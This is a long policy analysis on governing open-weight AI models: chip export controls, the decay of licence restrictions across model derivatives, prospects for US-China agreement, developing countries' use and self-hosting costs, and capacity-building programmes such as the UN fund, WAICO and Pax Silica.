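Developers also have ways around both measures. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. On the same day, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips, but does not say that any diversion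 had happened. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governments should regulate hardware because weights, which anyone can copy instantly, resemble encryption more than centrifuges. It proposes requiring several countries to agree before anyone activates a restriction built into chips, with public logs and expiry dates to prevent political abuse. Hardware is easier to count than files, but chip controls are a blunt way to deal with dangerous releases. They slow both a developer's medical model and its hacking model, whether or not it publishes either.

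### Do licence terms survive modification?

Developers often attach licence conditions to a model, such as a ban on using it for surveillance or malware. In principle, these conditions could apply in every country the model reaches, which no national law can do, but they usually disappear after the model has been modified a few times.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced 1,033,781 links between one model and another made from it. Of the models that began these family trees, 1,916 carried ethical restrictions. Those had 133,812 descendants within ten modifications, such as fine-tuning, compressing or merging.

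A program searched the licence texts for restrictions. On 200 licences that the team had checked separately, 96 per cent of those it flagged really did contain restrictions, and it found 91 per cent of all the restricted ones. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps:

share remaining after *h* steps ≈ 0.5^(*h* ÷ 1.31)

By this formula, 59 per cent of models still show the restriction after one step, 20 per cent after three and 7 per cent after five.

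Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records which terms applied to a model. This was possible for 38 per cent of models after one step, but for only 9 per cent after seven. They call the point where the figure drops below 20 per cent the "governance horizon", and found it at seven steps. The main cause was missing information. RedMonk (2026) found that almost 70 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no licence.

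Licence terms survive better in ordinary software than in AI models. In PyPI, a public library of Python packages, the average strictness of licences fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps and then roughly levelled off. Packages list the other packages they depend on in a form that computers can read, whereas a model's terms carry over only if each person who modifies it chooses to restate them. Terms are also lost when developers use models to build products. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that AI-specific licences survived in only 4.2 per cent of the transitions from a model to an application.

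Xu and colleagues simulated two kinds of repair. Copying the parent model's licence automatically made no difference to the horizon until the platform enforced the rule for more than half of the models with missing terms, because the original model in many family trees has no licence to copy. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50 per cent enforcement and 19.8 at 75 per cent. Part of that improvement arose because the simulation marked a model as restricted when nobody knew its original terms, which makes the record complete but may make it wrong.

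The study covers one platform on one date, and it measures whether people can see a restriction, which may still be legally binding after its text has disappeared. Even visible terms have had little backing from the courts. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites an argument that a developer can't sue somebody who got the model from another licensee, and that licensees have no duty to enforce the terms. It still predicts that private companies will comply, because breaking a licence is a legal risk. Licence terms therefore restrain few users other than businesses with lawyers.

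### What does a country gain by acting alone?

How much a national restriction helps depends mainly on whether the country's own developers make the best open-weight models. Suppose the United States stops an American company from publishing a model that can take over a small company's network. Attackers lose almost nothing if a Chinese model with the same ability is already public, but if the American model would have been the most dangerous one available, they have to wait until another developer catches up. At present, a restriction in China would usually delay attackers longer than the same restriction in the United States.

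Critics of unilateral rules emphasise their drawbacks. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably fail to slow China and would send the world's users to Chinese models instead. Tech Policy Press warns that broad export controls could push developers to work under more favourable laws elsewhere and leave officials knowing less about where models go. Both warnings are persuasive against sweeping restrictions but much less so against a rule that holds back one or two models a year, because few companies would move abroad to avoid it.

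A national testing rule is worth having even while foreign models lead, though a country acting alone should expect only three benefits. The rule would catch the first American model about to surpass all existing models in a dangerous field, and defenders could learn from the tests what to prepare for. Removing a prohibited foreign model from large platforms would also make casual misuse harder.

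### Could China and the United States act together?

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had spent a month discussing their own controls, which would limit overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI attended the meetings. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) cites three people who weren't authorised to speak. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that officials discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that American models such as Mythos had increased their concern. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, adds training data and chip designs to the possible controls.

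These were only deliberations, and the releases continued, from Kimi K3 later that month to Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In July, Uren suspected that the "golden age" of capable open-weight releases was ending, but that now looks premature.

China already has an export control law it might use to restrict open weights. In June, its Commerce Ministry put ten American companies on its export control list, barring domestic exporters from supplying them with dual-use goods and forbidding anyone in the world to pass Chinese-made ones on to them, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). If the ministry classed advanced weights as dual-use, it could claim authority over foreigners who uploaded copies, but it would have the same trouble enforcing this as Washington would. An effective control would also have to stop publication within China, because somebody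 would soon post abroad any weights published for Chinese users alone.

An agreement to restrict open weights would require China to give up some influence abroad. Open releases bring its companies attention and customers, and Sharma argues that foreign users come to depend on a supplier for the next version even though they can keep the last one. However, Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post, thinks that as open-weight models become nearly as dangerous as Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. If someone used a Chinese model in a serious cyberattack on Chinese companies, that would probably persuade Beijing faster than any diplomatic argument.

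Diplomacy has made less progress than the technology. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States and China, held its first digital and AI meeting on 23 July (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026, *Where the Weight Lies*), a day after the White House accused Moonshot of covert distillation. An APEC ministerial text on open-source AI can help governments agree on terms and aims, but APEC's commitments are voluntary, so the text can't oblige a member to hold back a model. Separate talks on AI safety between Washington and Beijing were due to begin in September. MacCarthy wants these to cover narrow technical dangers, and points out that the two countries' police already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

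Shared testing is the most promising place to start. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed that two governments can test a third country's model together. Doing the same with China would be harder, because each side would worry about revealing its best methods of attack. Conner (2026) also writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework allows the government to share models with other countries.

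Unlike most arms control agreements, an agreement on open weights would not need inspectors to discover a breach, because publishing a model is a public act. But discovering a breach after publication would be too late, so the agreement would need a fixed notice period before publication, long enough for both governments to test the model. It would also need to bring in other countries once their developers could build models this capable.

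## What do developing countries gain from open weights, and what do they still lack?

Any agreement between China and the United States to hold back weights would also affect countries that build on those weights but make no frontier models. Open weights give these countries a strong starting model that they can keep and adapt to their own languages. Control over the model is a more reliable benefit than saving money, which supporters often mention first. These countries still have to find the machines, engineers, data and tests.

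### Who uses open-weight models?

The usual measure of open-weight model adoption is downloads from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. These totals are grouped by the developer's headquarters, so they don't show where users live. They also count every request for a file, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a ministry that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million people adds one.

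Company figures are even harder to interpret. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months. Lambert and Brand had counted 153.6 million in February, or about 920 million over six months at that pace. Use may have grown quickly, but Alibaba may also be counting more models or platforms.

Microsoft estimates use by country from data its own products send back, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, and its use in Africa at two to four times that in other regions. The share was 11 to 14 per cent in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to O'Brien's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. But most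 of these people probably use DeepSeek's free chatbot, which gives them the benefit of the price but not the weights themselves.

The number of users is also small. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South. The gap had grown from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points since late 2025. In Uganda, the figure was below 8 per cent, according to iAfrica's report on the same data. If DeepSeek's market share there roughly matches its share of users, about 1 per cent of working-age Ugandans use it.

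*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) estimates that Chinese open-weight models appear in 37.1 per cent of 2026 research papers from Chinese institutions, but in only 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China. So the global download totals probably include a lot of use inside China.

The most direct evidence on governments' use of open weights comes from the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, compiled from public information. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's compilers, reports 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose how they were made, 23 start wholly or partly from an existing open-weight model.

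### What people have built

Uganda has about 40 languages, and the big AI companies cover few of them. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, made Sunflower to fill the gap. The team took two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 14 and 32 billion weights, and trained them further on about 750 million characters of text (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, *Sunflower*, 2025). Much of this text was not online. The team scanned out-of-print books, transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM, and collected dictionaries and proverbs.

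The main training run for the larger model took about 8 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 64 chip-hours. That would cost $256 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. This excludes failed attempts, later training and salaries. Collecting the data almost certainly cost far more. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work.

For the test, professional translators put 100 sentences about subjects such as banking, health and farming into 31 languages. The team then scored each model's translations from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the human ones. The larger Sunflower model averaged 0.40 in both directions, while the original Qwen 3 averaged 0.19. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model in the comparison, averaged about 0.35, and Sunflower came first in 24 of the 31 languages. Newer closed models may have caught up.

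Sunflower is much better at translation than at general knowledge. On general-knowledge questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, it scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for GPT-4o. A mother who asks about her child's fever could therefore get a fluent but wrong answer in her own language.

It is harder to establish how many people use Sunflower. Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* describes a voice service that uses Sunbird's speech and translation tools to give farmers in northern Uganda advice and market information, though those tools may not run on Sunflower. The number of regular users, or data on their harvests, would be better evidence of the model's value than a translation score.

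A Kenyan company, JibuDocs, turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Its founder, Sentai Simons, adapted a Chinese open model using about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. He says a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media, so the comparison is worth checking. A million dollars for a million files is $1 a file, which would pay for reading 200,000 tokens, or several hundred pages, at $5 per million tokens. The estimate is plausible only if the files are very long or JibuDocs has to process them many times.

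Closed models serve poor countries too. FarmerChat, an assistant from the non-profit Digital Green, advises over 1 million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. It relies on fine-tuned versions of small OpenAI models such as GPT-4o mini, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). In some services, other difficulties matter more than the choice of language model. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five prototypes in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that turn a farmer's speech into text, translate it, find an answer, and then translate and speak the reply. An error at any of these steps can spoil the advice, whoever owns the language model. Satisfaction was high among the 800 farmers in one study.

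### When does self-hosting save money?

An organisation that runs its own model pays a fixed monthly cost *F* for machines and staff, plus a running cost *c* per million tokens. A closed model has no fixed cost but charges a price *p* per million tokens. Self-hosting becomes cheaper above this monthly volume, in millions of tokens:

*F* ÷ (*p* − *c*)

Suppose Malawi's agriculture ministry puts its Chichewa farming model into service. The figures below are assumptions, except where a price is identified.

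- **Use.** 100,000 farmers each ask ten questions a month, which makes 1 million exchanges.
- **Length.** An exchange would take 1,500 tokens in English, counting the instructions, the question and the answer. Chichewa takes 1.5 times as many, so the service uses 2,250 million tokens a month.
- **Fixed cost.** Two rented chips at $4 an hour come to $5,840 a month. Part of an engineer's time adds $2,160, for a total of $8,000.
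- **Running cost.** Storage, bandwidth and monitoring cost $0.10 per million tokens.
- **Closed prices.** The leading American models that competed with Kimi K3 in July 2026 cost at least $5 per million tokens of input. GPT-4o mini's launch price works out at $0.26, with three tokens of input for every token of output.

| Closed alternative | Price per million tokens | Break-even volume, million tokens a month | Monthly bill, closed | Monthly bill, self-hosted |
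|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | $5.00 | 1,633 | $11,250 | $8,225 |
| Small model | $0.26 | 50,000 | $585 | $8,225 |

Hosting its own model saves the ministry about $3,000 a month compared with using the leading closed model, and somewhat more in practice, because closed developers charge extra for output. But it costs 14 times as much as using the small closed model. The right comparison is with the cheapest closed model that gives good answers in Chichewa. If a small one can do that, the ministry has no financial reason to host its own.

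The formula also assumes that *F* stays the same as use grows. At 50,000 million tokens a month, the service would process an average of 19,000 tokens a second. Two chips probably couldn't handle peak hours, so the ministry would need more, which would raise the break-even point.

The cost also depends on the language, because tokenizers split some languages into many more tokens than others. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With a 2024 OpenAI tokenizer, Swahili needed 1.4 times as many tokens as English, Zulu 1.6 times and Amharic 6.8 times. The assumption about Chichewa is based on the Swahili and Zulu figures, because the three languages are related. The same service in Ethiopia, using Amharic, could cost up to $51,000 a month with the leading model, though less if the instructions stayed in English. The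 small closed model would still cost at most about $2,650 a month. Câmara's figures come from one legal text, and he runs a company that develops language models, but anyone can repeat the count with public tools.

The ministry can avoid the fixed cost by renting an open model from a hosting company and paying by the token, but this works best with a standard model. If the ministry fine-tunes the model, the host will often want to reserve a machine for it, and the ministry will again pay a fixed cost.

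So self-hosting is cheaper for services that have heavy traffic or would otherwise need an expensive model. Malawi might still choose to host its model to keep farmers' data in the country, or to ensure no foreign government can switch the service off. Those are good reasons, but in this example acting on them could cost the ministry more than $7,600 a month.

### What a download does not supply

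**Chips.** Kimi K3 needs well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed (Ferrari, 2026, *The best AI you can own is Chinese*). New laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory can run models with roughly 120 billion weights.

Most users need much less than that. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about three-quarters of downloads. So the computing gap between the two leading countries and everyone else is less of an obstacle to using and adapting models than it looks.

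The gap is a serious obstacle to making a model from nothing. If Sunflower's training text had about 2.5 characters per token, it came to 300 million tokens, and the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

Ai2 needed roughly 19,000 times as much to train Olmo 3, which is well below the frontier. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that groups of countries pool their computing power and expertise. That could be enough to train a model like Olmo, but probably not one that rivals the leading closed models.

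A rule that blocked the open release of only the most dangerous models would still allow the small ones that most users need. It could affect these indirectly, because many small open models are distilled from large ones, but a developer can keep its largest model private and still publish small models distilled from it, as long as they pass the same tests.

**Electricity and connectivity.** A server with eight advanced chips draws around 10 kilowatts, plus cooling, and a public service needs that supply day and night. At 20 megabits per second, downloading Kimi K3's weights would take more than a week nonstop. Users have connection problems too, so Crane AI Labs adapted a Google model for Swahili speakers with poor internet access. The model has a billion weights, which is small enough to run on the user's device (Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*).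 A model that small will contain much less knowledge than a large one, so it suits translation and simple questions better than medical advice.

Developing countries still need engineers to choose a base model, clean the data, keep the service running and notice when the answers go wrong. Few ministries can hire people with the experience of Sunbird's Ernest Mwebaze, a former research scientist at Google. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that experts at a June 2026 workshop saw a large gap between governments' plans for sovereign AI and their ability to carry them out. Many of the projects had neither clear funding nor technical expertise. Training schemes and funds try to supply both.

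**Data and tests.** Sunbird could test only 31 languages because it couldn't find professional translators for the others. Volunteers found that the model sometimes answered in the wrong language, such as replying to Dopadhola in Acholi, a related language with more training data. Sunbird could fix such problems because its staff and volunteers speak the languages, while a foreign company would struggle even to notice them.

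In medicine these gaps can be dangerous. ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa* quotes a warning that a pregnancy in rural Kenya differs clinically from one in London, so a model without local data may give harmful advice. Cliniva, a health company in the same article, finds it too expensive to develop a local model, so it adds its own data and safeguards to existing open models.

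A model fine-tuned locally normally keeps its original tokenizer, as Câmara explains, so its users keep paying extra for languages that the first developer ignored. A different vocabulary can help a lot. The tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model designed for Portuguese, needed about 24 per cent fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua than the best global tokenizer. But changing the vocabulary requires retraining part of the model, as AI Singapore did when it adapted its SEA-LION models to 11 Southeast Asian languages.

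An adapted model can also inherit political bias from its base model. The China Media Project asked Sunflower questions in Luganda, repeating each one three times. Sunflower's answers described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator, though they were balanced on Taiwan's history. They also defended the high salaries of Uganda's members of parliament, while answers from the original Qwen models freely acknowledge public anger about the salaries. This second bias probably came from the local training, so a government that adapts a model can add its own bias as well as inherit a foreign one.

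### Do free weights lead to costly dependence?

Sharma, a law professor, argues that a country can download weights for free and still be dependent, because it needs suppliers for cloud services, chips, training and the next release. In her view, China is repeating what it did in telecommunications.

Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without asking Ethiopia to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded enormous contracts without competition and would be repaying the money for over a decade. To regain some bargaining power, it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, also a Chinese company. Removing such equipment proved expensive in the United States, where Congress set aside $1.9 billion to take it out of rural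 networks and the approved costs later reached $4.98 billion.

Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that a state used a Huawei back door for spying. China gained its influence by being a supplier that customers could not easily leave.

She sees the same pattern forming in AI. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and released an Arabic language model. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its paid cloud. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. If engineers learn these companies' tools and ministries buy their chips, the free models will have helped to sell Chinese hardware and cloud services.

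Sharma also gives good evidence against her own argument. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use a mix of American and Chinese base models, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. She describes the dependence as shallow today, and calls a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper", meaning that it can still switch suppliers.

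Sunbird chooses its models this way. Mwebaze tried American and Chinese models and chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better and was cheaper and easier to adapt. For newer work he used Google's Gemma, according to Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power, run on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who can't read. Sunbird AI now lists versions of Sunflower built on both Gemma and Qwen. The radio transcripts and scanned books work with any base model and would be harder to replace than the model itself.

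Developers in the wider market have also switched suppliers quickly. Among the new adaptations that Lambert and Brand tracked on Hugging Face, the share based on European models fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent, while Qwen's rose from 1 per cent to 69 per cent. No national phone operator could replace most of its network equipment in two years, so on this evidence the telecoms comparison does not hold for the weights themselves.

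Qwen's 69 per cent could still be the start of the concentration that Sharma warns about, but Qwen is less dominant among government projects. Of the 36 base models that projects in the Sovereign AI Index disclosed, 14 were Llama, 7 came from the French company Mistral, 6 were Gemma and 5 were Qwen. Qwen was gaining, with one new project in each quarter of 2025, but three of those four projects were in Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries are American partners, and they seem to have chosen Qwen without siding with China.

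The comparison works much better for hardware and cloud services. A government that has filled a data centre with one company's chips can't replace them cheaply, and its staff may know only that company's tools. This applies to American suppliers too. Sharma points out that African sovereign-AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants, and that Nvidia's deals with governments make them dependent on Nvidia. According to Stanford FSI, the main reaction abroad after Washington forced Anthropic's Fable offline was alarm that the United States could switch off a model that others relied on.

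*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals and electricity to chips, models and applications. It recommends that governments work out where they depend on others, use several suppliers and insist on portable systems.

The supply of new weights is harder to secure. A country can switch models easily only while at least two good developers keep publishing, and developers change their publishing decisions too often for a country to plan ten years of public services around them. Consensus Drift reports that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its original form, and that Alibaba had signalled a more closed approach. Ferrari notes that Alibaba then promised in July 2026 to publish the weights of a flagship model again.

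If open-weight releases stopped, the harm to a country would depend on what it uses the models for. A farm-advice service could keep using its old model, but within months a national cybersecurity team would struggle against attackers with newer tools.

A ministry can check how dependent it has become on its supplier by retraining its service on a rival base model once a year. To do this, it needs its own copies of the training data and test questions, which a contract can guarantee. If the retraining takes a few weeks, the ministry can still switch. If its staff can't do it without the supplier's help, having the weights will not protect the ministry for long.

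## What do capacity-building programmes provide, and what have they achieved?

Capacity-building programmes have mostly provided training so far. Governments and international bodies have also promised money, computing power and shared research centres, but they made most of those promises in 2026 and have had little time to keep them. Organisers usually report how many people they trained, but those counts are weak evidence of what the programmes achieved. The more convincing results come from small projects with a specific task, such as Sunbird's translation model for Ugandan languages.

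Governments want this help. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap, because a government can't do much about safety without people who can test models.

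### The United Nations: a forum, a network and a proposed fund

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the scientific panel and the Dialogue, by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. According to a May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva, the panel's tasks include informing and improving capacity-building efforts, and governments use the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and compare practices. Both bodies provide evidence and discussion, so countries that need chips or engineers have to get them from other sources.

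Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the points on which views seemed to converge. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four, including the need to build "capacity, not access alone" and to invest steadily in countries that lack computing power, data and skills. The summary also covers the ability to shape and govern AI, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Almost any government could agree to these points, and the summary is not binding. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) had asked for commitments with financing and measurable progress. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly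 has not yet mandated any later session.

The UN's most practical step so far is a network of training and research centres. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing prompted the idea, and Saudi Arabia and Kenya then urged other countries to join, Zawya reported. Members contribute largely in kind (Al Riyadh Daily, *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*). A university, for example, might offer teaching or computing time instead of cash. Fourteen countries had joined by India's AI summit in February 2026. On 5 July, representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework in Geneva (Shanghai Municipal Government, *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva*, 2026). The network plans to develop courses, promote open computing infrastructure and share knowledge.

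Contributions in kind make a network cheap to start, but they give the most influence to whoever has the most to offer. Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai helped coordinate the network's launch and has already trained officials from developing countries in AI ethics and security. Officials who learn to govern AI at a Chinese university will mostly learn a Chinese view, just as they would learn an American one at Stanford.

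The proposed fund is much less advanced. In New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, financed by voluntary contributions, to pay for digital skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. In July he said that the UN would soon propose a specific fund, according to Caixin Global (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to raise the money.

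Divided equally among about 130 developing countries, $3 billion comes to $23 million each. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would rent about 660 advanced chips for one year, leaving nothing for electricians or teachers. By comparison, Brazil alone plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from the same Fudan centre.

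Guterres's report describes the fund's aim as a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models in every country. The fund would look too small for creating frontier models, but that isn't its purpose. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN's scientific panel concluded in November that countries can successfully adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. A country could do a lot of useful work with $23 million, so the more serious doubt is whether donors will pay.

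### China: a new organisation and 5,000 places

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, though it is not part of the UN. Vietnam, Iran and several other countries signed later that month (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), and the total soon reached 37.

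The best outside description of WAICO is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Under the agreement, a council of members makes decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. SESEC lists capacity building first among WAICO's priorities, to be pursued through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. WAICO also aims to encourage members to build "open-source ecosystems" together.

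That phrase doesn't oblige Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI to publish anything. In the same month, Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models, and they could impose them without obviously breaking a promise to encourage an ecosystem. A government that wants a dependable supply of weights would need much firmer wording. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists increasing access to AI technologies and services as another of WAICO's objectives, and a Chinese cloud company could do that by selling subscriptions.

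Xi Jinping made more specific offers in his speech at the conference that followed. China would give developing countries 5,000 AI training and seminar opportunities over five years, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fortune (2026) reported that he also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that warns of dangerous weather. According to Caixin Global, China would also work with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN to set up centres for applying AI.

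Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight people from each of 130 countries. The pledge covers both two-day seminars and year-long training for regulators in how to test models, and the longer training could matter much more. Yao and the other Fudan researchers want cooperation to go beyond buying equipment, access to platforms and short-term training, and to include local computing infrastructure, models for neglected languages and tools for safety evaluation.

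China pays for the places, but it is less clear what it expects in return. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will become a genuinely plural organisation or a way of spreading Chinese-led standards. WAICO's members don't seem to regard joining as choosing a side. Eight of the 14 early members of the UN network are also in WAICO, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. Kazakhstan belongs to both and has also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative.

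### The United States: exports, supply chains and company courses

Under American programmes, other countries are mostly customers or suppliers. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export "full-stack" packages, in which American companies combine chips, models, security and applications. The government can help with financing. A foreign ministry that buys a package gets a working system quickly, but whether its staff learn to adapt or test the system depends on the contract. American export policy can work against the programme. Cameron Kerry of Brookings wrote in July that Washington's order against Anthropic's latest models had damaged its hopes of exporting American AI.

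Pax Silica focuses on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its summit in June 2026, and the United States signed a separate statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" with 34 other countries. Tanner and colleagues describe a State Department call for funding applications, published on 1 July. The department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, for a total of between $3 million and $150 million.

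The money is for a digital platform to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals by verifying who sent them and where they came from. The first trial is with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Panama could gain a useful system and some staff skilled in checking cargo, but it would not learn how to run or regulate AI. The platform might also benefit Washington, its funder, by helping to trace smuggled chips.

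Company courses reach far more people than government ones. Microsoft, for example, promised in January 2025 to train 10 million people in India by 2030. That is 2,000 times the number of places China has offered to all developing countries, though the figures aren't really comparable because a company can count a short online course. Companies also have a commercial reason to teach people to use their own products.

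The clearest results of American involvement have come from two projects outside these programmes: Sunflower, which an American foundation helped to fund, and FarmerChat, which runs on OpenAI models. In both cases, an organisation started with a need it understood and then looked for a model to meet it. That would be hard to do through a large export package.

### Programmes led by developing countries

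The African Development Bank, which is majority-owned by African governments, runs the AI 10 Billion Initiative with the UN Development Programme (UNDP). They launched it in Nairobi in February 2026. UNDP staff visited the bank's headquarters from 5 to 7 October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that work will start in five countries.

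Development banks often take more than eight months to approve a single loan, so the initiative's eight months of preparation aren't evidence of failure. But the billions in its name are money that the partners hope to attract. The bank also projects that inclusive use of AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's economy. That forecast covers AI across the whole continent, so it doesn't measure this initiative's benefits.

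Saudi Arabia is rich but belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It has delivered more training than most. Its Women Elevate programme has trained over 6,000 women from 86 countries, and 89 per cent completed the course, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The programme has already trained more people than China has promised to train in five years. If the 6,000 are those who enrolled, about 5,300 finished. The completion rate is better evidence of the course's value than attendance, since people tend to abandon courses that waste their time, but it doesn't show whether any of these women found work in AI or did their existing jobs better.

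At its February summit, India promoted a different kind of help. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, which refers to a charter on wider access to basic AI resources and a shared collection of tools and tests for trustworthy AI. Leading companies also committed to strengthening evaluations in more languages and settings. If they do, health ministries could, for example, learn whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Amharic before putting it in clinics. The South Centre admires the summit but calls the declaration's language aspirational. Companies are supposed to report their progress through a voluntary international framework, so those that do nothing risk little beyond harm to their reputations.

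### How much has been promised and how much delivered?

| Programme | Who pays | What organisers promised | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN network of centres | Members, largely in kind | Courses, open computing infrastructure, shared knowledge | Framework signed, July 2026 |
| UN global fund | Voluntary donors | $3 billion for skills, data and computing | Still a proposal, July 2026 |
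| China's training and weather tool | China | 5,000 places; access for 30 countries | Pledged, July 2026 |
| Pax Silica platform | United States | Three awards of $1 million to $50 million | Call for applications, July 2026 |
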